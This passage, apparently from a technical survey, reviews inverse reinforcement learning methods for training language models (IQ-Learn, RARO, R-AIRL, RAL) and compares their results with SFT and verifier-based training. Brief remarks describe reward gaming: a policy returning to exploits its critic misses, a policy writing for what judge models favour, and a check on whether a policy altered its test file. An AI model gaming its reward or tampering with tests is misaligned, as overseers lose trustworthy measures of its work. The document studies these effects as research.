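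Garg and colleagues describe two other restrictions that fit the same framework. One caps the reward's range and corresponds to the total variation distance. The other limits how fast the reward can change between similar inputs and corresponds to the Wasserstein-1 distance. The second fits the simplicity argument more closely, because it ties the reward of an unseen text to the rewards of similar texts in the data. It worked on small control tasks but was harder to stabilise in complex ones. Wulfmeier and colleagues did not try it on language.

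### The experiments

Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters and Gecko, a member of Google's PaLM 2 family. The tasks were school mathematics problems (GSM8k), one-sentence summaries of news articles (XSUM), summaries of forum posts (TLDR), and English-to-German translation (WMT22, with 285 million examples). The researchers compared IQ-Learn with likelihood training, likelihood training plus an entropy bonus, and, on T5, Ho and Ermon's adversarial method. IQ-Learn began with a short warm-up of pure likelihood training.

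They plotted quality against diversity, as Caccia and colleagues had recommended, and measured diversity with Self-BLEU. On T5, IQ-Learn's gains in quality were "small but notable", and its gains in diversity were larger. With likelihood training, stronger entropy bonuses lowered accuracy on GSM8k considerably. On XSUM, a bonus with a weight of 0.1 severely degraded the larger likelihood-trained and adversarial models.

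The PaLM 2 experiments varied the sampling temperature, so these results can't be an artefact of sampling everything at temperature 1. IQ-Learn reached higher quality than likelihood training on all three tasks tested, mainly at low temperatures. Likelihood training was still on the frontier in part of the lower-quality range.

The results are clearest on translation, where likelihood training with beam search scored 32.34 BLEU on the test set. Adding the penalty raised the score to 34.63 with λ = 0.5, the value that did best on the development set. The test score changed little over an eighteenfold range of λ (34.84 at 0.05 and 34.35 at 0.9), which suggests that having some penalty matters much more than its strength. Likelihood training was overfitting on this task, and the researchers used early stopping, so part of the benefit may be ordinary protection against overfitting.

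Experiments with less data support that reading. On small subsets of XSUM, T5-base trained by likelihood peaked early and then got steadily worse, and the decline was largest on the smallest subsets. Training with IQ-Learn avoided this decline, and an entropy bonus did not produce the same robustness. On GSM8k, IQ-Learn's advantage persisted across dataset sizes. The gains tended to be larger with small datasets and long answers, a pattern that Wulfmeier and colleagues connect to compounding errors. But a penalty that discourages extreme probabilities would also help most when data are scarce, whether or not errors compound.

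### What it costs, and what sampling adds

The method is attractive in practice because it takes little computing time. The table gives times in milliseconds per update. The last row is the additional time to generate a batch of text, a step that adversarial imitation requires but the offline form of IQ-Learn doesn't.

| | T5-base | T5-large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 189 | 422 | 1,031 |
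| IQ-Learn | 196 | 606 | 1,355 |
| Adversarial imitation | 451 | 1,064 | 1,410 |
| Generating a batch | 443 | 1,345 | 1,823 |

The penalty adds 4% to the time per update on the smallest model and 31% on the largest, so the overhead may not stay small as models grow. These times also depend on hardware and implementation.

Wulfmeier and colleagues also tried an online version, which applies the penalty to the model's own samples as well as to demonstrations. For T5-base on GSM8k, accuracy hardly changed but diversity improved considerably. On translation, replacing a tenth of the mixture with samples gave 34.50 BLEU with the setting that scored best on the development set, which was no better than the offline result.

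They explain the small difference with a toy maze in which 10% of moves go wrong. When the agent could step back after a mistake, online training beat offline training by more than 11% in success rate. When it couldn't step back, like a language model without a backspace, the difference was much smaller and within the margin of error.

Adversarial training remained difficult even from likelihood-trained checkpoints, partly because the policy controls when the text ends. If the discriminator's rewards are negative, each further token lowers the total, so the policy learns to end the text at once. Positive rewards tend to make it write until it reaches the length limit, because each token adds to the total. For XSUM, Wulfmeier and colleagues also added the likelihood loss to the policy's objective. Without it, the summaries ran to the length limit and their quality fell. Adversarial training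 was "highly challenging to stabilize" with the newer PaLM 2, so they compared only IQ-Learn and likelihood training on that model.

### Does the learned reward track quality?

If IQ-Learn recovers something about the task, its reward should be higher for better answers. To test this, Wulfmeier and colleagues had the trained models answer the validation prompts, summed the implied rewards along each answer, and compared the totals with standard task scores. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

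| Task and score | IQ-Learn | Likelihood training |
|---|---|---|
| TLDR, ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| TLDR, ROUGE-2 | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| WMT22, BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| GSM8k, accuracy with a calculator | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The correlation on translation rose with λ. The low correlation on GSM8k makes sense, because accuracy there depends only on the final number, whereas the reward is summed over every token of the working.

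This is the best evidence in the paper that the method learns a useful reward, but the baseline is weak. Likelihood training leaves the level of the logits undetermined, so a reward computed from those levels contains an arbitrary offset for each prompt, and one would expect a correlation near zero. The plain log-probability of the answer would have been a stronger baseline. The correlations are also computed across different prompts, so some of the agreement may come from recognising easy prompts rather than good answers. Finally, the rewards come from the online version, in which the model's own samples make up a tenth of the mixture, and not from the offline version, which takes less compute. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that including these samples was important for consistent results.

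The experiments test the models only on held-out examples of the tasks they were trained on, so the scores don't show whether the learned rewards carry over to new situations, as the case for IRL assumes they do. Garg and colleagues note a related limitation of IQ-Learn, that its rewards depend on the environment in which it learned them and so can't simply be reused elsewhere. This matters less for text, because appending tokens works the same way in every task, but that doesn't settle whether the rewards carry over to new subjects and new kinds of prompt.

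### Rewards for whole answers

*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same question with maximum-entropy IRL, using a reference model and a reward defined on whole answers.

A small example shows why they expect a benefit. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the reference model gives each probability 1/3, and the data contain only the third answer. SFT drives that answer's probability to 1. If the reward must lie between 0 and R, and β is the weight on staying near the reference model, the IRL policy gives that answer probability exp(R/β) / (2 + exp(R/β)). With R/β = 2, this is 0.79, which leaves about 0.11 for each of the others. The difference from SFT comes entirely from the cap on the reward, because without it the reward could grow until the answer's probability again approached 1. The squared penalty also restricts the reward's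 size.

They built two algorithms. The first trains a separate reward model to score demonstrations above the policy's answers, then uses it to train the policy. They tested this algorithm on chat data with a 1-billion-parameter reward model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, both from the Pythia family. It beat SFT when a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers, but that larger model had also selected the 10,000 demonstrations. The test therefore shows that the method can learn the larger model's scoring rule, but is weaker evidence of what people would prefer.

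The researchers got a more informative result with pairs of answers ranked by humans. They trained on only the preferred answers, then compared the probabilities the model gave the two answers in each test pair. SFT gave higher probability to the rejected answers on average, while both IRL algorithms gave higher probability to the preferred ones.

The second algorithm drops the reward model and uses the policy's implied reward, log π − log π_ref. Li and colleagues call the resulting gradient remarkable, because it contrasts demonstrations with the model's own answers. But with fresh answers it reduces to the SFT gradient, as Swamy and colleagues found for a version of SPIN. The practical algorithm differs from SFT for the same reasons that SPIN does, its nonlinear loss and its reuse of older answers. SPIN is the special case that generates answers once per round, and Li and colleagues regenerate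 them more often. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks, from commonsense questions to mathematics:

| Generations per two passes through the data | Pythia 1.4B, 2 passes | Pythia 1.4B, 4 passes | Zephyr 7B, 2 passes | Zephyr 7B, 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.27 | 37.27 | 59.48 | 59.48 |
| 1 (SPIN) | 37.35 | 37.18 | 60.32 | 61.02 |
| 5 | 37.36 | 37.69 | 60.71 | 61.03 |
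| 8 | 37.43 | 37.57 | 59.85 | 60.25 |

The paper's main improvement on the 7-billion-parameter model was from about 59.5 to 61.03, but SPIN nearly matched it, reaching 61.02 with the same number of passes. When answers were generated eight times, that model scored lower than SPIN. On Pythia, the best result was 0.42 points above the SFT average of 37.27. These benchmarks may be a poor measure of the effects of a reward learned from chat, because they mostly test knowledge and reasoning that the models acquired in pretraining. Even so, the evidence that the IRL view improves on SPIN is weak.

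Yu, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Distillation*, used IQ-Learn for another purpose, training a small language model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). They found that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model put at least 90% of its probability on its top seven tokens, on average, and they restricted the student's choices to the teacher's most likely tokens. This shrinks the space of possible texts, but the student still starts from a pretrained model.

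### Pretraining from scratch

Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that the offline loss could eventually extend to pretraining because it needs no sampling, but they leave this to future work. In 2025 and 2026, nobody appears to have published an attempt to pretrain a language model from scratch by IRL. Sun and van der Schaar's survey of IRL for language models covers only post-training. The nearest precedent is still the GAN that de Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained on news sentences in 2019.

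Several groups have brought reinforcement learning into pretraining, but with rewards they designed themselves. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model writes out reasoning before it predicts the next token and earns a reward if the prediction matches the real text. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) does something similar with the next segment of text. *RLP* (2025) also has the model reason before it predicts, and gives a reward at every position without a verifier. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) argues for such methods in general, on the grounds that books and web pages usually omit the intermediate steps of solving a problem. All of this work fixes the goal in advance, so none of it tests whether inferring a goal from the text would help.

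The squared penalty may not help much at that scale. Its clearest benefit so far is that it reduces overfitting on small datasets, and overfitting is less of a problem when a model sees most of its text only once or a few times. If the 31% overhead on T5-XL carried over, likelihood training without the penalty could process nearly a third more text in the same time. Pretraining data also include much writing that nobody would want a model to imitate. Wulfmeier and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using such text in place of the model's own samples in the online version, where the penalty on the reward would apply to it but it would not count as a demonstration.

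## Learning to reason from expert answers: the RARO experiments

Wulfmeier and colleagues trained on complete answers, including the working for mathematics problems. But much expert work is available only as a final result, such as a textbook's answers to its exercises or a poem without its drafts. A model that reasons before it answers must produce the missing working itself, and likelihood training has no simple way to teach this. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) used IRL instead. Its method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), beat SFT by a wide margin on puzzles, mathematics and poems. However, the SFT models in these experiments answered without reasoning, so part of the margin may come from the reasoning rather than the reward.

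### A sum over every chain of reasoning

Write q for the question, z for a chain of reasoning and a for the final answer. A model that reasons first gives an answer the probability

π(a | q) = Σ π(z | q) π(a | q, z), summing over all chains z

Likelihood training needs the logarithm of this sum. RARO's chains could run to 2,048 tokens, so there are far too many possible chains to add up. Sampling a few chains gives an estimate, but a poor one when good chains are rare. Suppose one chain in a hundred contains the key step and leads to the expert's answer with probability 0.9, while the other ninety-nine lead to it with probability 0.0001. The true probability of the answer is about 0.0091. A batch of 16 sampled chains misses the key step 85% of the time. The estimate is then about 90 times too low, and the batch contains no example of the reasoning that the model should learn.

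Sampling can still work when good chains are more common. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared methods that reward the model based on how probable the expert's answer is after the chain it writes. The simplest reward is log π(a | q, z), whose average underestimates the logarithm of the sum over chains. JEPO, an earlier method, reduces this error by taking the logarithm of the average probability over several chains. VeriFree uses the probability itself as the reward, which is right on average but close to zero for any long answer. None of these methods learns a reward, so they make a useful comparison for RARO. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) instead describes training a second model to infer the reasoning from the question and answer together.

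### From the sum to a game

IRL avoids the sum by learning a reward r(a, q) that depends only on the question and the answer. Cai and colleagues assume a policy that maximises expected reward minus β times its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, and it is zero only when they agree. The best policy has the exponential form already described for training with a reference model:

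π*(a | q) = π_ref(a | q) exp(r(a, q)/β) / Z(q)

where Z(q) makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

β log Z(q) − β × KL(π, π*)

The policy affects only the second term, and that term is largest when π equals π*.

The reward should then make the expert answers as probable as possible under π*. The log-probability of an expert answer is log π_ref + r/β − log Z. The first term is fixed, and the gradient of log Z is the average gradient of r/β over the policy's own answers, so

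gradient = (1/β) × (average gradient of r on expert answers − average gradient of r on the policy's answers)

This is the maximum-entropy gradient from earlier with a reference model added. It no longer includes the sum over chains, because we can sample an answer by having the policy generate its reasoning and answer, then keeping only the answer. Like Shi and colleagues, Cai and colleagues sample from the policy they are training rather than the best policy for the current reward, but Cai and colleagues don't reweight the samples.

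The formula for π* also holds if the KL penalty covers the reasoning as well as the answer. The optimal policy then multiplies each reasoning chain's probability by a factor that depends only on the chain's answer, so chains that reach the same answer keep their relative frequencies. The reward therefore favours reasoning that leads to good answers, whatever steps it takes.

The reward comes from a discriminator, which Cai and colleagues call a critic. This language model reads a question and an answer, reasons about them, and gives the verdict "expert" or "policy". The reward r is the probability that the verdict is "expert". Raising r on expert answers and lowering it on the policy's answers is equivalent to giving the critic a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. The policy gets a reward of 1 when the critic labels its answer "expert". Both can therefore train with GRPO, a policy gradient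 method that compares each output's reward with the average for a group of outputs to the same prompt.

### Keeping the game stable

This version worked badly. As the policy improves, a single answer gives the critic less evidence, and its verdicts become random, which adds noise to the policy's reward. Cai and colleagues therefore have the critic compare the policy's answer with the expert's, as in TextGAIL. The critic picks the answer it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie.

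On the puzzle and mathematics tasks, a tie earns the critic a reward of 0.55 and the policy 0.6. A critic that can't distinguish two answers would average 0.5 by guessing, so it earns slightly more by declaring a tie. It earns more by choosing an answer when its chance of being right is above 55%. After about 150 training steps, the critic declared a tie for around 70% of pairs.

RARO uses one network as both policy and critic, which saves memory and lets a single training batch contain both kinds of output. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a separate judge, which can be larger than the policy. In RARO, half of the critic's examples come from a replay buffer that holds all the policy's past answers. Without it, the policy can return to old exploits that the critic can no longer detect.

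Cai and colleagues removed each part in turn and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath, a large collection of mathematics problems with short answers:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate networks for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic does not reason | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |
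| SFT, for comparison | 35.7% |

The standard error is about 1.9 points, so the effect of sharing the network could be chance. The last two changes to the method eliminated its advantage over SFT. A critic that didn't reason labeled every pair a tie, which left the policy with nothing to learn from. Without the buffer, the critic's reward swung widely after about 300 steps, and the critic again ended up labeling every pair a tie.

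### Puzzles, mathematics and poems

The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, which had been trained to follow instructions but not to reason. In the Countdown puzzles, the model had to make 24 from four numbers between 1 and 50. GPT-5 supplied the expert answers, and Cai and colleagues dropped the puzzles it couldn't solve. For poetry, they took about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation and had GPT-5 write a prompt for each. GPT-5 also judged the results by choosing between the model's poem and the original.

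In the table, "rationalisation" means SFT on expert answers with explanations added by the untrained model. "Likelihood reward" means reinforcement learning with a reward based on the probability the model assigns to the expert's answer after its own reasoning. Iterative DPO trains the model to prefer expert answers to its own, in up to three rounds.

| Method | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poems preferred to the original, 7B |
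|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 2.0% | 29.6% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT | 40.7% | 35.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Rationalisation | 12.5% | 34.5% | 48.6% | 5.1% |
| Iterative DPO | 40.4% | 33.0% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Likelihood reward | 2.2% | 37.7% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 41.3% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7% | 50.9% | 66.2% | – |

RARO nearly matched training with a verifier on Countdown but scored well below it on DeepMath. On DeepMath, its lead over the best other method without a verifier grew with model size, from 3.6 points to 8.2. On Countdown, both RARO and verifier training did worse with 3 billion parameters than with 1.5 billion, and Cai and colleagues could not determine why. Each RARO training step took 15% longer than a step with a verifier on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath, and RARO also needed more steps.

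RARO solved more Countdown puzzles when it had more tokens for reasoning. It solved 33.1% with 256 tokens, fewer than SFT, then matched SFT at 512 and reached 54.4% at 2,048. When the model trained with 2,048 tokens was given 4,096, it solved 61.3%. That is higher than the verifier-trained model's 57.7%, but that model had only 2,048 tokens.

In the transcripts, the model uses the extra tokens to search for an answer. Given 19, 11, 48 and 6 and a target of 24, it tried nineteen combinations, labelling each "too high" or "too low", before it found 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)). The search was crude, since the model repeated several combinations and wrongly labelled 36 and 50 "too low". Still, the training data contained only finished expressions, with no examples of a search.

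The poetry result is harder to interpret because no human readers took part, and a policy trained against one language model's judgement may learn to write poems that language models rate highly. Training was also less stable than on the other tasks, with the rewards of both the policy and the critic rising and falling.

### How much of the gain comes from the reward?

Unlike the SFT baseline, RARO learns a reward, trains on the policy's own output, and reasons before answering. Reasoning alone can make a large difference. On DeepMath, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, which was free to reason, scored 44.2%, slightly above the 42.3% it scored after SFT had taught it to answer straight away.

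The rationalisation baseline is meant to isolate the effect of reasoning. It uses the same expert answers, and the resulting model reasons before it answers. At 7 billion parameters, it scored 6.3 points higher than plain SFT on DeepMath, about two fifths of RARO's lead over SFT. But the baseline doesn't control for the quality of the reasoning. The model sees the answer when it writes each explanation, so its explanation of a Countdown puzzle can go straight to the solution, whereas solving one takes trial and error. This probably explains why rationalisation did so much worse than SFT on Countdown. The model also gets no practice at solving problems, since it trains only on fixed texts.

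Training with the likelihood reward is a closer comparison, since it uses the same algorithm as RARO and also includes reasoning and practice. In principle, only the reward differs. With its learned reward, RARO scores 8.2 points higher on DeepMath at 7 billion parameters and 52 points higher on Countdown.

However, Kwiatkowski and colleagues got much better results from a likelihood reward. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH, a set of competition problems. SFT without reasoning scored 18.3%. When the model always picked its most probable token, the log-probability reward scored 56.8% and a verifier 55.9%, so adding reasoning and practice was enough to match a verifier without a learned reward. With random sampling, the log-probability reward fell to 44.2%, against 55.4% for the verifier. If a likelihood reward could match the verifier on DeepMath too, it would beat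 RARO there.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues' gradient has one term that rewards the chain and a second that raises the probability of the expert's answer after each sampled chain, as SFT would. Cai and colleagues describe only the reward for the chain. Their log-probability version also puts a floor on the reward, so every expert answer less probable than about 1 in 22,000 gets the same reward, which may have removed most of the signal on Countdown. They tried another version without this floor and reported whichever did better, so the floor can't be the whole explanation. Countdown puzzles also often have several solutions, and a likelihood reward penalises a chain that leads to a solution other than GPT-5's. Joshi and colleagues raise this objection to likelihood training, and here it is a reason to prefer a learned reward.

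The case for a learned reward is also stronger for long answers. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained models on proofs and general instructions, the log-probability reward shortened the reasoning to between 5 and 17 tokens, formatting included, and the models did no better than with SFT. They can't fully explain this, but in the untrained models, longer reasoning was associated with a lower probability for the expert's answer. RARO's reasoning doesn't collapse this way when it writes poems. Training with the likelihood reward also included reasoning and practice, but its win rate was only 3.9%.

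Training against a discriminator isn't enough by itself either. *Right in the Right Way* includes runs where the discriminator was the only reward. On bug fixing, the model learned to make small edits like a human programmer's, but its fixes weren't correct any more often. On a version of Countdown in which the model fills in a program file, accuracy hardly improved. Both models reasoned before answering, but their discriminators didn't reason and had no expert answer to compare with. RARO also lost most or all of its advantage over SFT when its critic lacked either reasoning or an expert answer.

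### What the critic had to infer

The prompt for RARO's critic already states the goal that the critic should, in theory, learn from the expert demonstrations. For Countdown and DeepMath, the critic is prompted to compare two answers to a mathematics problem and determine which is correct. One of the two is the expert's, so on DeepMath a critic can do well by checking whether the answers agree, which is roughly what a verifier does. RARO's derivation doesn't cover this pairwise comparison, because the reward in the derivation depends only on the question and one answer.

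Cai and colleagues do not report an experiment with a frozen critic, which would receive the same prompt but no training. This comparison would show how much of the reward came from the demonstrations and how much from the prompt and pretraining. The critic has as many parameters as the policy, so if RARO benefits from a simple reward, the simplicity probably comes from the instruction to look for correct answers.

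The critic learned to judge answers without an expert answer for comparison. After training, Cai and colleagues had the policy write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and used the critic to choose one through a knockout tournament. This raised accuracy at 7 billion parameters from about 58% to 68.4%. On Countdown, a tournament raised accuracy from 54.4% to 75.0%. The researchers didn't compare this method with taking the most common answer, which often improves accuracy too. For poems at 7 billion parameters, the tournament left the win rate at 25.0%, so the critic's preferences among the policy's poems had little to do with GPT-5's preferences.

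### Rewards from expert reasoning

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses demonstrations that include the reasoning. Its SFT baseline therefore reasons too, which removes one of the three differences. Its method, R-AIRL, trains a critic to estimate the probability D that each token belongs to good reasoning, and uses log D − log(1 − D) as the token's reward.

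A critic that learns to separate expert text from the policy's text may only learn to recognise the expert's style. Fanconi and colleagues therefore put both kinds of text on both sides:

- The positive examples are the expert's reasoning and any reasoning by the policy that reaches the expert's final answer.
- The negative examples are the policy's reasoning when it reaches a different answer, and expert reasoning with errors added.

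For school mathematics (GSM8K), they added errors by flipping plus and minus signs, changing numbers slightly, or swapping the final answer with an earlier result. For the multiple-choice tasks, ChatGPT wrote a plausible argument for each wrong option.

The researchers applied the critic to the last token only, to every fifteenth token, or to every token. They always averaged the rewards over the text and gave all its tokens equal credit, so the policy never learned directly which step was wrong. The table shows accuracy with the last-token reward, which usually worked best. MMLU-Pro contains exam questions from many subjects, and MedReason contains medical exam questions.

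| Task | Model | SFT | R-AIRL, last token | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 83.3% |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6% | 90.4% | 91.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% | 48.5% | 53.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2% | 43.3% | 48.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9% | 55.6% | 57.1% |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4% | 67.1% | 69.2% |
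| MedReason | Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5% | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4% | 68.9% | 71.8% |

The gains on GSM8K are large. Elsewhere they are at most 1.7 points, within the margin of error of about 2 points, and SFT did better with Llama on both tasks. On the much harder problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, SFT and R-AIRL both scored between 2% and 5%. Rewarding every token was risky, and with Qwen2.5-7B it lowered GSM8K accuracy to 38.4%. Fanconi and colleagues don't give scores for the untrained models, so it isn't clear whether R-AIRL taught them school mathematics or SFT on short human solutions made them worse at it.

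The GSM8K gain also depends on comparing final answers. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, treating all expert text as positive and all policy text as negative gave a score of 31%. Sorting the policy's texts by whether they matched the expert's answer raised the score to 56%, and adding errors to the expert texts then changed it by at most 2 points. R-AIRL needs no external verifier, but comparing the policy's answer with the expert's verifies it when the expert's answer is right and has only one form. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simple method with access to verification can outperform any method that only imitates expert reasoning, and that the gap widens as the computing budget grows. R-AIRL's advantage over SFT on GSM8K may be an example of this.

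The critic can also locate errors. Fanconi and colleagues inserted one mistake into each of a set of correct solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With Llama, the drop came within one token of the mistake 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. The mistakes were altered signs and numbers, though, much like those the critic had trained on.

Fanconi and colleagues tested transfer by using a critic trained on one task to choose among 16 answers on another. This was more accurate than choosing at random in all 18 combinations of tasks and models. The largest gain was 13.0 points, on GSM8K with a critic trained on medical questions. The critic trained on GSM8K itself also gained 13.0 points there, and several other pairs in the table match exactly, so some entries may be copying errors. Taking the most common of the 16 answers, which requires no critic, gained 15.6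 points on GSM8K. They did not train a policy on a reward learned from another task, which would test transfer more directly.

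## A separate judge as the only reward: the RAL experiments

In Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), Bou and colleagues trained a separate judge that rates one answer at a time, whereas RARO's critic sees the answer beside the expert's. On arithmetic and code, RAL did as well as training with a verifier, though it doesn't use one. On a chemistry task, it beat verifier training, but ordinary likelihood training beat both by a wide margin.

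### One round of training

The training data are prompts, each with a reference answer but no reasoning. One round goes like this:

1. The policy makes several attempts at each prompt, usually eight, and reasons before each answer.
2. A format check gives malformed outputs a reward of zero and keeps them from the judge, so that no reasoning leaks into the judge's input.
3. The judge receives the prompt and one final answer. It outputs a single token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The probability of A, written D, is the policy's reward.
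4. GRPO updates the policy, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.
5. The judge trains as an ordinary classifier on the reference answers and the policy's answers.

The best possible judge outputs D = ρ / (ρ + π), where ρ is how often the references give this answer to this prompt and π is how often the policy does. Suppose a question has one correct answer, which the references always give and the policy finds with probability p. The best judge then gives every wrong answer 0 and the correct answer 1/(1 + p). The reward for the correct answer falls from 0.91 at p = 0.1 to 0.5 at p = 1, but GRPO rescales rewards within each group of attempts, so on such a task this judge has the same effect as a verifier.

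Ho and Ermon's reward, −log(1 − D), has no upper limit. Bou and colleagues found that training was more stable with D itself as the reward. *Right in the Right Way*, which also uses D as the reward but in a different method, proves that the policy's average reward from the best judge is ½ − Δ/4. Here Δ is the sum of (ρ − π)² / (ρ + π) over all answers, where ρ and π are an answer's probabilities under the references and the policy. The average therefore peaks at 0.5, when the policy's distribution of answers matches that of the references.

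If the judge becomes too accurate, almost every answer gets a reward near zero and the policy has little to learn from. RAL therefore has an update gate, which skips the judge's training step while the judge's recent accuracy is above a threshold (90% for multiplication, 75% for the other tasks). After 20 or 50 skipped steps in a row, the judge trains anyway.

For the hardest task, writing grant abstracts, Bou and colleagues added two more safeguards. They filled a third of each of the judge's training batches with answers replayed from the last 500 batches, along with their references. They also kept two copies of the judge. They trained one and used the other to supply the rewards, moving it only 0.5% of the way towards the first at each update, so the reward changed smoothly.

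### Results on tasks with a hidden verifier

Three tasks had a verifier, which Bou and colleagues used only to measure results, not in RAL's training. The policy for each was a Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters for multiplying four-digit numbers, 1.7 billion for Countdown-Code, and 8 billion for converting a molecule's structure to its formula. In Countdown-Code, the model fills in a Python file with an expression that combines three or four numbers to reach a target.

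| Training | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Molecule to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.5% | 44.9% | 94.5% |
| Verifier | 93.8% | 85.8% | 67.9% |
| Verifier multiplied by judge | 92.5% | 85.4% | 77.6% |
| RAL, judge the size of the policy | 86.1% | 71.8% | 77.3% |
| RAL, larger judge | 94.9% (4B) | 87.8% (32B) | 81.6% (32B) |

RAL appears to have matched the verifier on the tasks in the first two columns. Its leads there are within the margins of error, which are about 2 points. RAL also trained for longer, and the table gives each method's best result from regular checks during training, which favours longer runs. The Countdown-Code figures are average rewards, and the verifier gives 0.2 to a well-formed submission that fails. If all the failures were well formed, RAL solved about 85% of the puzzles and SFT about 31%.

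SFT scored 0.5% on multiplication largely because its models answered without reasoning, as in the RARO experiments, and the task is hard to learn that way. The lack of a reward had little to do with it. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers without written working, and the models got less than 1% right. They learned the digits at both ends of the product but never the middle ones, which depend on many partial products and carries. When the researchers also trained the network to predict the running sum behind each digit, it learned the task completely, with no written working and no reward. Bai and colleagues call this extra training signal an inductive bias. With it, likelihood training succeeded at multiplication, as RAL did with reasoning and a reward.

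The judge's prompt gave it information about the goal beyond the examples. For multiplication, the prompt describes the references as exact products. For Countdown-Code, it lists the rules of the puzzle and states whether the policy altered the file that tests the solution. As with RARO's critic, comparing the judge with an untrained one given the same prompt would show how much the examples added, but Bou and colleagues don't report that comparison for these tasks.

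RAL does show that a critic can work without reasoning or an expert answer to compare with, both of which RARO's critic needed.

### Where likelihood training won

In the chemistry task, the model reads a molecule in SMILES, a notation that represents a structure as a line of text. Ethanol, for example, is CCO. The notation leaves out most hydrogen atoms, so the model has to infer them. Carbon forms four bonds and oxygen two, so the first carbon has three hydrogens, the second has two and the oxygen has one, which gives the formula C2H6O.

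SFT reached 94.5%, 13 points above the best RAL result and 27 above the verifier. Bou and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning matters less on this task. That is plausible because the number of hydrogens on an atom depends mostly on its own bonds, so a network can count the hydrogens on each atom in parallel and add them up. Multiplication can't be split up this way because carries link the digits.

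This task also suits likelihood training because each molecule has one formula, so Joshi and colleagues' objection about alternative correct answers doesn't apply. A demonstration gives the model the whole answer, whereas reinforcement learning gives it one number for each attempt. Even training on the correct reward fell far short of SFT, so inferring the wrong reward can't be the only cause of RAL's deficit.

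*Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) reports a similar case in diagnosing failures of AI training runs. SFT on 1,200 demonstrations raised the score on hard cases from about 0.31 to 0.785. Sixty steps of reinforcement learning with a verifier added only 0.22 percentage points, which could be chance, and 0.33 points on unfamiliar cases. Most of the errors left after SFT were the same in every attempt, which leaves GRPO few differences between attempts to learn from.

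This weakness of GRPO may explain why RAL beat the verifier on molecules. If a model succeeds one time in ten, all eight attempts at a question fail 43% of the time. A verifier then gives every attempt the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from them, but a judge may still rate some wrong formulas above others. Bou and colleagues found that rewards differed within many more groups of attempts under RAL.

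But another row of the table casts doubt on how much this explains. When the reward is the verifier's verdict multiplied by the judge's score, wrong answers still earn zero. Correct answers to a question are nearly always the same formula, so they earn nearly the same score, and GRPO's rescaling removes the difference in size between that score and the verifier's reward. This reward should therefore work much like the verifier alone, yet it scored 9.7 points higher. The published margins of error are about what sampling 800 test questions would produce, so they don't appear to include variation between training runs. Some of RAL's 13.7-point lead over the verifier could come from that variation.

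### Is the reward simple if the judge is large?

Larger judges gave better results on all three tasks. In multiplication, judges with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters nearly matched the verifier after 2,000 steps and fully matched it by step 3,000, while the 0.6-billion judge still trailed. In Countdown-Code, the smaller judges stopped helping or made the policy worse. The 14-billion judge came close to the verifier, and the 32-billion judge, which had about 19 times as many parameters as the policy, had overtaken it by step 4,000. For grant abstracts, Bou and colleagues used a judge with 235 billion parameters to train a policy with 32 billion.

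The small judge's failure is awkward for the argument that rewards help because they are simpler than policies. In Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiments, a small reward model was enough. The large judge could still be learning a simple function, but that would leave unexplained why a small judge couldn't learn it.

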